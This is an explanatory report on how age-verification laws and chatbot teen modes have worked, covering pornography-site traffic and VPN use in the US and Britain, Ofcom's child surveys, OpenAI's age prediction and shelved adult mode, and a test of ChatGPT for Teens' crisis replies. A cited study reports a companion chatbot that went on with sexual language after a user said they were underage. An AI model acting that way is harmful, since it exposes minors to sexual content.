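Digital ID services could let users give their passports to fewer companies, since they verify a person once and then confirm the person's age to other services. However, the ID company would hold records on far more people, so a single breach there could expose more of them. Few of the services that Ofcom examined had begun to use checks that carry over from one service to another, so for now an adult who joins several of them may have to prove their age each time.

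## What changed when laws required age checks

In a test of an age check, a child who fails the check and leaves counts as a success, even if the child watches the same material on another site a minute later. Laws that cover many sites at once give researchers a chance to see where people go. Most of the studies concern pornography in the United States and Britain, and many cover only adults or people of unknown age.

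### How to measure the effect of a law

Searches for a website might fall by 20% in the months after a law takes effect, but a summer lull or a new rival could have caused some of that fall. Researchers can account for this with a natural experiment, which compares places with the law to places without it. If searches fell by 20% in the state with the law and by 5% in similar states without one, the estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that searches in both groups would have moved in parallel without the law.

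A single neighbouring state is often a poor match. The synthetic control method mixes several states in fixed proportions to make a better one. To study Louisiana, for example, researchers choose weights that make the mixture follow Louisiana's searches as closely as possible before its law took effect. They then keep those weights and see how far Louisiana departs from the mixture:

Effect in a given week = searches in Louisiana − (w₁ × searches in state 1 + w₂ × searches in state 2 + …)

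The weights on the comparison states cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The best weights minimize the sum of squared gaps between the real and synthetic state in the weeks before the law. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) built a synthetic Louisiana for Pornhub searches from Alabama (31%), Oklahoma (16%), Maryland (15%), Illinois (15%), Delaware (13%) and small shares of other states.

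The comparison can still mislead if something else changed in Louisiana at the same time, or if the law also affects the comparison states, as it might near a border.

### Searches in US states

Louisiana's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect in January 2023. It requires websites whose content is more than one-third pornographic to check visitors' ages using government identification or a commercial service. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law 6–3 in June 2025. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

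Pornhub, one of the two largest pornography sites, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all users, including adults, in nearly every other state with an age-check law. XVideos, the other, is based in the Czech Republic and kept operating without checks. Lang and colleagues therefore expected searches for Pornhub to fall and searches for XVideos to rise. They also expected more searches for the word "porn" and for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in a state without such a law.

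The data came from Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity from 0 to 100, where 100 is its peak. The series ran from January 2022 to October 2024, and laws had taken effect in 14 states by the end of that period. Because the laws started on different dates, the researchers used a generalised form of synthetic control. This method estimates the trends shared by states without laws, and how strongly each state with a law followed those trends before its law took effect.

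| Search term | Average change over 12 weeks, in points | Change over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −33.8 | −51% |
| XVideos | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| VPN | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| porn | +3.5 | +4.3% |

Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so its fall outweighed the rise for XVideos, even though the percentage changes were similar. For every 300 Pornhub searches and 100 XVideos searches before a law, there were about 147 and 148 afterwards. The total fell 26%, from 400 to 295. Almost a third of the searches Pornhub lost reappeared at XVideos. The two sites make up only about 40% of the market, so some of the missing searches may have gone elsewhere.

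Lang and colleagues reran the analysis with different start dates, comparison methods and other choices, producing 800 estimates for each search term. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98% of the estimates and searches for XVideos rose in 98.6%, but searches for VPNs rose in only 81%. Every estimate that contradicted a prediction came from an analysis that used the day a law passed as the start date, before anything had changed for users.

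The researchers also preregistered the study in May 2023, after seeing what happened in Louisiana but before most of the other laws took effect. The states whose laws came later are therefore the better test. The researchers departed from their plan by cutting the list of search terms and dropping a check that would have applied the method to states without laws. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same percentages.

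In most of these states, the study measured the effect of Pornhub's departure rather than of an age check. The exception is Louisiana, where searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points, close to the average for all the states. Louisiana's check was less intrusive than most, because it could confirm that someone was over 18 without identifying them to the site. So even a fairly private check may put off about as many people as a complete block.

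None of these figures measures what children saw. Google Trends does not separate searches by age, so a 51% fall could mean that most minors gave up and most adults stayed, or the reverse. People can also reach a site without searching, through a bookmark. Worldwide, searches for both sites had correlations above 0.8 with estimated traffic, but that relationship may not hold after a law pushes people towards VPNs. Google assigns searches to states by internet address, so a Texan's search through a VPN server in New York would count as a New York search.

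### Where the viewing time went

A later study, *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), avoids the VPN problem. It used browsing records from about 550,000 Americans who had installed tracking software from the research company Comscore. The software records visits even when a VPN is on, and Comscore knows where each panel member lives. The records cover 2022 to 2024 and more than 200,000 adult sites.

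Brown and colleagues compared states before and after their restrictions began with states that had none. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites:

- 50 hours were on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there.
- 30 hours continued on restricted sites through a VPN.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones.
- 10 hours stopped.

Only half of users' time had been spent on sites that complied with the age-check laws. They kept 60% of that time by using a VPN and 20% by switching sites, and gave up the remaining 20%. The researchers found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25, and the pattern held for several weeks.

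VPNs can badly distort other traffic data. With the same figures, someone who could not see VPN use would think that all 50 hours on restricted sites had vanished and that 10 had reappeared elsewhere. They would calculate a 40% fall instead of the real 10%. VPNs may also explain part of the 26% fall in searches for the two largest sites.

Non-compliance by sites limited the laws' effect even more. If every site had blocked these users, and they had again kept 60% of their viewing through VPNs, total time would have fallen by 40%. That estimate is optimistic, because people with no unblocked sites left might have used VPNs more. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check providers on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, but described compliance among adult sites as low. Their automated search could have missed checks that appear only after a user logs in.

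In another 2026 study, which Brown and colleagues summarise, Agarwal and colleagues compared website traffic in five states with age-check laws and ten without. They also found that some users moved to sites without checks and that total visits to 24 popular sites fell. However, only the Comscore data make it possible to divide the remaining use between VPNs and other sites.

The Comscore panel included only adults, but Brown and colleagues argue that the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds is a useful guide to that of teenagers. It helps their case that the experiment involved a total block, which is nearly the same as an age check for a minor who could not pass one, though much harsher for an adult who could. Still, a twelve-year-old may not know what a VPN is, and may be using a tablet that a parent controls.

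The panel also consisted mostly of desktop computers (87% of devices), although people watch most pornography on phones. It misses private browsing, which could be a large gap. In a British Ofcom survey, 52% of people who watched online pornography said they always used private browsing for it. If they guard their privacy in other ways too, such as by using VPNs, the true share of viewing that continues through VPNs could be higher than 30%.

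### Traffic and VPNs in Britain

British law has required age checks since January 2025 on sites that publish their own pornography, and since 25 July 2025 on sites that carry users' uploads. Ofcom had more success than the US states in getting large sites to comply. By June 2026 the ten most popular pornography sites all had checks. Of the top 100, 64 had checks and another ten blocked British users. XVideos was among the sites with checks. Ofcom had opened investigations into 88 adult sites, and 73% of those had since added checks or blocked British users.

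The estimated number of daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the July deadline. Ofcom took the estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. Among 58 sites that Ofcom could classify by whether they had introduced age checks, visitor numbers dropped sharply at those with checks and stayed broadly stable at those without. However, ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

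The share of people who stopped may differ from the one-third fall in visitors, because someone who visits three sites in a day is counted three times. If he proves his age on one of them and ignores the others, the total falls by two, even though he may watch as much as before. The data also exclude people who connected to a VPN before they started browsing. Ofcom compared Britain only with its own past, so the figure includes any change that would have happened without the law.

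Much of the fall probably came from adults. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults who watched pornography said they had cut down since the checks began. An American experiment shows that a check can easily put adults off. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues offered 1,635 people access to R-rated material without telling them the study's real purpose. Almost everyone (99%) completed a tick-box check, but only 23% to 27% completed one that asked for government identification. Traffic can therefore drop sharply even if few minors were using the site.

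The number of people using VPN apps in Britain each day rose from 1.2 million before the deadline to 2.2 million, and stayed higher than before after the initial surge. Ofcom cannot tell how many of the extra million were children, but its surveys suggest that some were. In October 2025, 4% of parents said their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months, and another 3% said their child was using one more often.

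By March 2026 a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months. Only 5% of all the children surveyed said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people, though some others may not have wanted to admit it. In a separate survey by the charity Childnet, young VPN users most often gave safety and privacy as their reasons.

Changing sites takes less effort than installing a VPN. When Ofcom tried general searches for pornography in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites that had no age check and did not block British users. In a similar test of Microsoft's Bing in June, the share was 54%. Both companies apply stricter settings to users they think are children, but Ofcom searched without logging in.

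### What British children encountered

Ofcom surveyed children before and after age checks became mandatory and found little change overall. For its Children's Online Safety Tracker, it asks 11- to 17-year-olds what harmful content they remember seeing in the past four weeks. About seven in ten remembered seeing some in March and April 2025, and the share was similar in November and December, according to STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*. Ofcom's review in October 2026 also found no significant change over the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

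The survey was large enough to detect a sizeable improvement. About 1,400 children answered the questions on harmful content in the first round and 1,600 in the second, so the margin of error on the change is roughly three or four percentage points. But in the headline question, a child who saw one harmful post counts the same as a child who saw fifty. The result would have stayed at seven in ten even if the law had cut the typical number from fifty to five.

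The overall figure also combines many kinds of content. Fewer children reported seeing posts that encouraged them to take harmful substances or showed cruelty to animals, according to Our Safer Schools (2026), an online-safety programme. Reports of content about suicide, self-harm or bullying stayed level or increased. The share of children who said they had seen harmful content on TikTok rose by nine percentage points, according to the Lisbon Council's *Service Associated with Recalled Exposure to Harmful Content (11-17y)*.

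Age checks on pornography sites could have done little about most of this. In the second round, 35% of the children said they had come across harmful content while scrolling through a feed, and only 1% said they had searched for it. Many social media companies did not require an active age check to view their feeds. Some relied on age prediction instead, which Ofcom suspects missed large numbers of children.

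For pornography, Ofcom has a more direct measure but no proper baseline. It installed tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, and recorded 28 days of browsing for each child between October 2025 and March 2026. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) reports that 54 children, or 8%, visited a pornography site. About half of these, 4% of the panel, visited at least one site without an age check and so probably saw pornography. The rest visited only sites with age checks.

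The median visit lasted five seconds, and 65% lasted less than ten. Visits would be this short if children left when a site asked for identification, or if they were closing unwanted pop-ups. But a few seconds can be long enough to see something on a site without an age check, so the short visits are reassuring only for the sites that had one.

Some sites show nothing until the user has passed the age check. Others first show a page of suggestive but supposedly non-pornographic pictures, and ask for proof of age only when the user clicks on a video. Visits to the second kind lasted about twice as long on average (37 seconds compared with 19), probably because children looked around before they reached the check.

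Ofcom also tracked children before the July deadline, but it changed its recruitment and checking methods so much that it advises against comparing the two rounds. The exception is five children who visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after the site introduced checks, which Ofcom takes as a sign that the checks worked. But four of the five visited more sites than before. In the first round, one 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and none on other pornography sites. In the second, he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one that had no check.

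These five cases show that displacement happens among children, but they exaggerate how common it is. Ofcom selected only children who visited pornography sites in both rounds, so the comparison leaves out any who stopped after the checks arrived. Following every child who visited such a site in the first round would give a fairer estimate.

### Younger and less determined children

The British tracking data offer some support for the idea that age checks protect younger children more. In a month, 5% of 8- and 9-year-olds visited a pornography site, compared with 7% of 10- to 12-year-olds and 13% of 13- and 14-year-olds. The older visitors also seem to have been more likely to reach a site without an age check. If the panel had equal numbers of children at each age, about 30% of the visitors aged 8 or 9 reached an unchecked site, compared with 40% of those aged 10 to 12 and 60% of those aged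 13 or 14.

Those percentages are based on very few children. Only about three of the 8- and 9-year-olds reached an unchecked site, so one more or fewer would change the result a lot. Older children might also have been better at finding such sites before the law. But VPN use also rises with age, from 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds to 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who had watched online pornography, 77% had used a VPN at some point.

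Whether a child is looking for pornography seems to matter, as well as the child's age. Of the children who visited a pornography site, 62% arrived from a search engine at least once, which suggests that they were looking for it. Many of the rest may have followed a link or opened an advert by mistake. A blank page with an age check removes most of the risk for children who arrive by mistake, because they have no reason to try another site, but a child who is looking for pornography can go back to the search results and try another one.

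One of the 701 children in the panel accounted for more than half of the group's total time on pornography sites. This child visited only seven sites of sexually explicit cartoons, none of which had an age check. Ofcom left the child out of most of its averages; including the child raises the average time per visitor from 26 minutes a month to 68. Checks on the largest sites could therefore protect most children who stumble on pornography while barely reducing the total time children spend watching it.

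Older teenagers also got into services that had checks. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that were supposed to keep them out. Ofcom concluded that the checks had made little difference to this age group, and said the companies had begun to fix weaknesses such as the lack of a challenge age. In these cases the checks themselves failed. Such failures can be hard to see in the pornography figures because it is so easy to find a site without checks.

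### Australia's minimum age of 16

In December 2025 Australia began barring under-16s from major social media platforms. The American digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that such laws will do more harm than good, especially for young people, and that they undermine freedom of speech. This objection would apply even if no children got around the ban.

Brown and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and colleagues (2026) in which Australian teenagers reported using VPNs to evade the restrictions. These reports are evidence that evasion happens, but finding out how many children stopped using the restricted services, and for how long, requires a survey of children who had accounts before the ban.

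The number of accounts that platforms remove does not show how many children stopped using them. One teenager may have several accounts, and may open another with a false date of birth as soon as those are removed. Others can keep watching videos without logging in. Platforms are also most likely to miss the children whose profiles already gave an adult age.

Displacement may work differently on social media than on pornography sites. Pornography sites are close substitutes for one another, and a user can switch alone. A fourteen-year-old who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends who stay, and gains little by joining an app that none of them use. She has less reason to get around the ban if most of her friends lose their accounts too. The same law could therefore succeed or fail depending on how many children it removes at the start, and the results for pornography are a poor guide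 to which will happen.

### Age checks for AI chatbots

The pornography laws in these studies mostly do not cover AI chatbots. The US state laws apply to sites where a substantial share of the content is pornography (more than a third in Louisiana). A general-purpose chatbot that sometimes writes a sexual story would be unlikely to reach that threshold, but a website that mainly offers AI-made pornography could.

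The British rules have a different gap, because the Online Safety Act's definition of pornographic content excludes material that consists only of text. A pornographic picture from an AI image generator can fall within the definition, but a sexual text conversation with a chatbot does not, however explicit. The duty to keep children away from pornography therefore does not require a text-only companion app to check ages.

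None of the studies described above measured whether an age-check law changes how children use AI chatbots or what the chatbots say to them. Yet eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and some in both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

If lawmakers require age checks for chatbots, the American results suggest measuring use of the services that don't comply as well as those that do. A law that only the best-known chatbots obeyed would leave companion apps run from abroad in the same position as XVideos. Some teenagers would move to those apps, and figures for the well-known chatbots would show only that they had left. The 10% fall in viewing time is not a forecast for chatbots, though, because a teenager who has confided in one for months may be less willing to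 switch than someone choosing between two video sites, and may also try harder to get past the check.

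## Predicting age from how an account is used

Pornography laws mostly don't cover chatbots, but OpenAI has introduced its own age check. In January 2026 it began running age prediction on consumer ChatGPT accounts, and it planned to extend this to the European Union a few weeks later. Users who give their age as 13 to 17 go into the restricted mode automatically, so age prediction is mainly meant to find minors who registered as adults.

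### What happens to a flagged account

According to OpenAI's January announcement, the software uses conversation topics, times of use, the age of the account, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. If a 14-year-old registers as 19, one of these signals is false. OpenAI gave no error rate in the announcement but said it would use the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy.

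A flagged account stays open but moves into the teen mode. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using the account with the restrictions, according to OpenAI's help page. Adults who want to remove the restrictions can start a selfie or ID check with Persona in the account settings. Users who show an ID may cover its number as long as their name, photo and date of birth stay visible. The settings also show whether OpenAI treats the account as a minor's or an adult's.

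Some adults ended up in the teen mode after the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who felt that having to prove their age to leave it invaded their privacy. These complaints confirm that adults are sometimes misclassified, but they can't show how often, because adults who don't notice or mind the restrictions have no reason to complain.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

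OpenAI's plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica also relied on age prediction. In September 2025 the company said that ChatGPT would default to its under-18 version whenever the software could not confidently predict a user's age, according to Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the erotica plan a month later. When critics objected, he compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported.

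OpenAI first planned to launch this adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to early 2026. In March it postponed the launch again, saying other work was a higher priority. The mode would have produced explicit text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Eight outside specialists who advise OpenAI on users' wellbeing had all opposed it, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly find ways to access the mode.

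On 26 March 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely, according to the AFP story *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). It said it first wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that engineers had struggled to retrain models built to avoid sexual content. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors saw little profit in the idea and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation. Errors in age prediction added to these worries, but OpenAI had several other reasons to stop, so its decision is weak evidence of how bad the errors were. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*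 (2026), that the adult mode still had no launch date.

### Two reported error rates

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget, which relayed the report, called this an "age verification" fault, but OpenAI's reply to the Journal was about its prediction algorithm, which it said performed to industry standards. OpenAI added that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

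Later that month, coverage of the shelved adult mode gave a different figure. The Next Web wrote that internal testing had found an error rate of about 10%, and Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) put it at "more than 10%". Neither article specifies whether the errors were minors classified as adults or adults classified as minors.

The Journal's 12% and the "more than 10%" figure may measure different things. An error rate for all users counts both minors classified as adults and adults classified as minors, and it mostly reflects the second error because most users are adults. Suppose that minors hold 10% of accounts and the software classifies 12% of minors as adults. For the overall error rate to be 10%, the software would have to classify almost 10% of adults as minors. Alternatively, "more than 10%" may be a loose version of the Journal's 12%.

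None of these reports describes the users in the test. A 12% rate would be less worrying if most of the minors who passed were a few months short of 18 than if many were 13. The rate also depends on how readily the software flags an account, which OpenAI can change at any time. In NIST's laboratory test, one of the best face-estimation algorithms wrongly passed about 1% of 14- to 17-year-olds, but at a challenge age that also sent most young adults to a further check.

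### Does 12% mean 12 million children?

About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget. Several news sites multiplied that number by 12% to get 12 million, or implied that result. In *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*, da Costa wrote that age verification "fails for 12 million minors".

That calculation assumes that all 100 million depend on age prediction, but anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 enters the teen mode without it. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, described the same two routes, a stated age or a prediction.

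Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its teenage users claim to be adults. Ofcom found that 22% of British children with a social media profile had one that listed an adult age. If the same share applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to rely on age prediction to identify 22 million teenagers. If the prediction missed 12% of them, about 2.6 million would remain in the adult version.

That could be too low, because teenagers who claim to be adults may be harder to detect than teenagers in general. If the software missed half of the 22 million, 11 million would get through, close to the 12 million in the headlines. The headline figure would also be right if OpenAI had tested its whole process, including the age question at sign-up, on a representative sample of all its teenage users. The estimate is therefore possible but unsupported. Torney and Radesky wrote in August 2026 that outsiders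 did not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in.

Even if 12 million minors had been in the adult version, they might not all have had access to erotica. Accounts differ on what OpenAI planned to require. AFP wrote that the feature was for verified adults, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that ChatGPT's app code mentioned planned age verification. But The Next Web described a system based on prediction instead of identity checks. If every user had needed to pass a check, the number of minors who got in would have depended on Persona's error rate. If a prediction had been enough, every minor the software mistook for an adult could have used the adult mode.

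### How often a flag is wrong

How many flagged accounts belong to minors depends partly on the share of minors the software catches and partly on the base rate, the proportion of minors among the accounts it examines.

If 100 of 1,000 accounts registered as adult belong to minors, software that catches 88% of minors flags 88 of them and misses 12. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults, that adds 45 accounts. About a third of the 133 flagged accounts then belong to adults. The 5% and the number of minors are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published either figure.

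The next table varies the two invented numbers, with the software catching 88% of minors each time.

| Minors per 1,000 accounts | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 88 | 45 | 34% |
| 25 | 5% | 22 | 49 | 69% |
| 100 | 10% | 88 | 90 | 51% |
| 100 | 1% | 88 | 9 | 9% |

When few users are minors, even a small error rate among adults produces more wrong flags than correct ones. In the second row, most people asked by email to verify their age are adults.

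Appeals correct many of these errors but can also let minors into the adult version. Suppose that in the first row 40 of the 45 adults verify their age, and four of the 88 minors also pass Persona's check. The teen mode would then hold 84 minors and only five adults. But 40 adults would have handed over a selfie or an ID, and the number of minors in the adult version would have risen from 12 to 16. The software would not detect those four later, because OpenAI does not run it on verified accounts.

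### A week of claiming to be 13

The most detailed outside test comes from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is linked to the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The institute's staff opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and posed as young adolescents. Over seven days in late August and September 2026, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework, summer camps and needing a parent's permission. In some prompts they said outright that they were 13 and in middle school.

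None of the accounts moved into the teen mode. ChatGPT often acknowledged the information in its replies, and in some it correctly gave the user's age as 13. Yet the testers saw no extra safeguards and no request to verify their age. ChatGPT can evidently use a stated age in its replies without changing the account's safety tier. A parent who reads such a reply could easily assume the teen protections are on.

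One message is a poor reason to reclassify an account, because an adult might be writing dialogue for a novel, pasting in a daughter's question or remembering their own school days. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts a clue only after establishing that it concerns the person typing. A mention of school or family trouble is not enough to classify the user as a minor, but several weak clues that fit together can be, if nothing stronger contradicts them.

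They tested the system on artificial Chinese conversations in which nobody stated an age. Many of the adult examples resembled the teenage ones, such as university students asking about exams. The system's F1 score for minors, which combines the share of minors found with the share of flags that are right, was 6.37 percentage points higher than when the same family of language models was asked directly. But half of the test conversations came from simulated minors. On a real service with far fewer minors, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, as in the table above.

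The institute's testers gave ChatGPT much more than one ambiguous remark, which seems enough to trigger OpenAI's rule of defaulting to the safer experience when in doubt. Either the software classified these users as adults with high confidence, or OpenAI does not apply the rule to every account with a stated adult age.

The software's confidence may have been justified, because the testers were adults and their writing style or patterns of use may have shown it. If so, leaving them in the adult version was correct. The accounts were also new, and the signals OpenAI lists include account age and usage over time. A real thirteen-year-old's account with six months of history would have provided more evidence of the user's age.

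The test was smaller than it looks from the number of prompts. OpenAI classifies accounts, so each account is one trial, however many messages it sent. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a high detection rate on new accounts. If the testers used only three accounts and the software had an 88% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all three would be less than 2 in 1,000, assuming independent errors. The 12% figure may come from accounts with longer histories, or the software may have treated real teenagers differently from adults who imitate them.

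*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of age-check methods, points out that people could evade a system that needs a long account history by opening a series of accounts and abandoning each one before prediction begins to work. If ChatGPT's software needs several weeks to predict age, a teenager who starts a new account every fortnight might never be put in the teen mode.

Researchers could gather the missing evidence from real teenagers without OpenAI's help. Because the settings menu shows each account's age category, they could recruit families, find the teenagers who had registered as adults, and ask them to open the menu on accounts they already use. The share no longer listed as adults would be the detection rate for genuine users. Researchers would have to recruit the teenagers without first asking whether ChatGPT had restricted their accounts, since those who had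 just lost access might be more eager to take part.

### Evidence from other services

Meta also builds age prediction into its products, and YouTube estimates users' ages from their viewing behaviour. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, which calls this approach age inference, concludes that "no clear data exists" on how effective it is.

According to the review, prediction has an advantage over a one-off check because it can run continuously, so it may detect when a child starts using an account that an adult created. OpenAI gives up this advantage once an account is verified, even if a child later uses it.

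Failures of this kind can be hard for a company to notice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) describes faults in software that estimates age from speech. Each would probably have made a child-safety mechanism useless without showing up in the logs and output checks that operators usually monitor. A minor whom ChatGPT has wrongly classed as an adult would also be hard to notice, because the account works normally and the minor has no reason to report the mistake.

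In late 2025 Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional AI characters, went beyond a teen mode and barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access by 25 November. To enforce the ban, it planned to combine its own age-prediction model with outside age-check technology.

A complete bar stops the teenagers it identifies from having the conversation at all, so it doesn't depend on how well a chatbot handles a vulnerable teenager. But it also makes each classification error more serious. An adult misclassified as a minor loses access to some topics on ChatGPT but would lose the main reason to use Character.AI.

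The bar can also take away something teenagers value. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied heavily on companion chatbots, found that some supported stronger protection for minors but still objected to sudden, total restrictions. Some had used the chatbots to cope with distress, and users asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. Another user in the study told a chatbot during a roleplay that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language. Such accounts can't show how common either experience is, but in the roleplay, as in the ChatGPT test, stating an age in the conversation did not bring the expected protection.

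A bar also gives teenagers a stronger reason to register as adults. Suppose 20% of a service's minors would lie about their age to avoid a mild teen mode, and 40% would lie to avoid a complete bar. If prediction caught half of those who lied, 10% of all minors would pass as adults under the teen mode and 20% under the bar. Those who passed would have the open-ended chats that the company had banned for minors.

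## Tests of chatbot modes for children and teenagers

Once a service has recognised a teenager, the remaining harm depends largely on what its restricted mode lets through, which is r in the earlier model. The most detailed outside test of such a mode is the Youth AI Safety Institute's study of ChatGPT for Teens. The institute used accounts registered to teenagers, so OpenAI's software did not have to guess anyone's age, except where testers posed as 13-year-olds on accounts registered to adults.

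### How the institute tested ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers' accounts, rather than a separate app or model. It launched on 18 August 2026. The institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since 13 July, and it reran the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September, after the new features had reached its accounts. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch.

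In the first round, testers posed as 13-year-olds with a linked parent on some accounts and as 17-year-olds without one on others. The second round used the same kinds of accounts and added free accounts and other ages. Testers generally kept the default settings.

The test included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the replies. Testers recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. The institute did not calculate how often its testers agreed. They could easily disagree about what counts as encouragement, though they would rarely do so about whether a reply names a hotline.

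The institute compared two versions of a restricted mode. Teenagers' accounts already had extra protections before 18 August, and the institute did not run the full set of prompts on adult accounts. The results show what the relaunch changed and what the current mode misses, but r can't be calculated from them.

### Replies to teenagers in crisis

The next table covers the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

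| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Gave any resource (hotline, professional or general medical) | 77% | 74% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

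ChatGPT became more likely to advise teenagers to involve an adult they trust (about 14 more prompts out of 201) and less likely to give them a hotline (about 20 fewer). The number of replies that gave any resource also fell by about six, which could easily be chance. The two larger changes are harder to explain by chance.

About a quarter of the replies after the launch gave no resource. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource both before and after the launch. The institute's standard for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%, which Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* justifies by saying that a miss can be fatal. ChatGPT therefore fell short of the standard on the most dangerous topic, but the new mode did not cause the shortfall.

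The use of hotlines changed very unevenly between topics.

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline, before | Replies naming a hotline, after |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Changes in how ChatGPT handles particular topics seem a more likely explanation than a general decline in quality, which would not have raised the figure for substance use from 4% to 58%. Sending everyone to a hotline would not be a good solution, because teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, though the institute's experts judged that none of them needed one.

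The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on the matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, often one that checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% contained a question afterwards. A doctor or counsellor would normally ask such questions to judge how urgently the teenager needs help.

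The institute's clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice to be sound, and in some areas better than before. On a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT refused to help hide signs of an eating disorder from a parent, recognised symptoms of physical danger, and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

### The new model that arrived during the test

OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT on 6 August, during the institute's first round of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the new models, paying users moved from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, and free users got a smaller model, Luna. The institute says it ran its first tests in July and early August, so many of the "before" replies probably came from the old model. It acknowledges that its results cannot separate the effects of the teen mode from those of a change of model.

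Replies appear to depend partly on the model, based on OpenAI's own figures. In simulated conversations where a difficult user kept pressing about self-harm, 96.7% of replies from the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% of Sol's. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but said it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried Sol with real users. Sol's answers to a set of health questions were also about a fifth shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the new model may account for some of the shortening the institute noticed.

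If the institute ran enough of its prompts between 6 and 17 August, it might be able to better separate the effect of the teen features from that of the model change by comparing those replies with the later ones. Any difference would be more likely to come from the teen features, since the main model change would already have happened.

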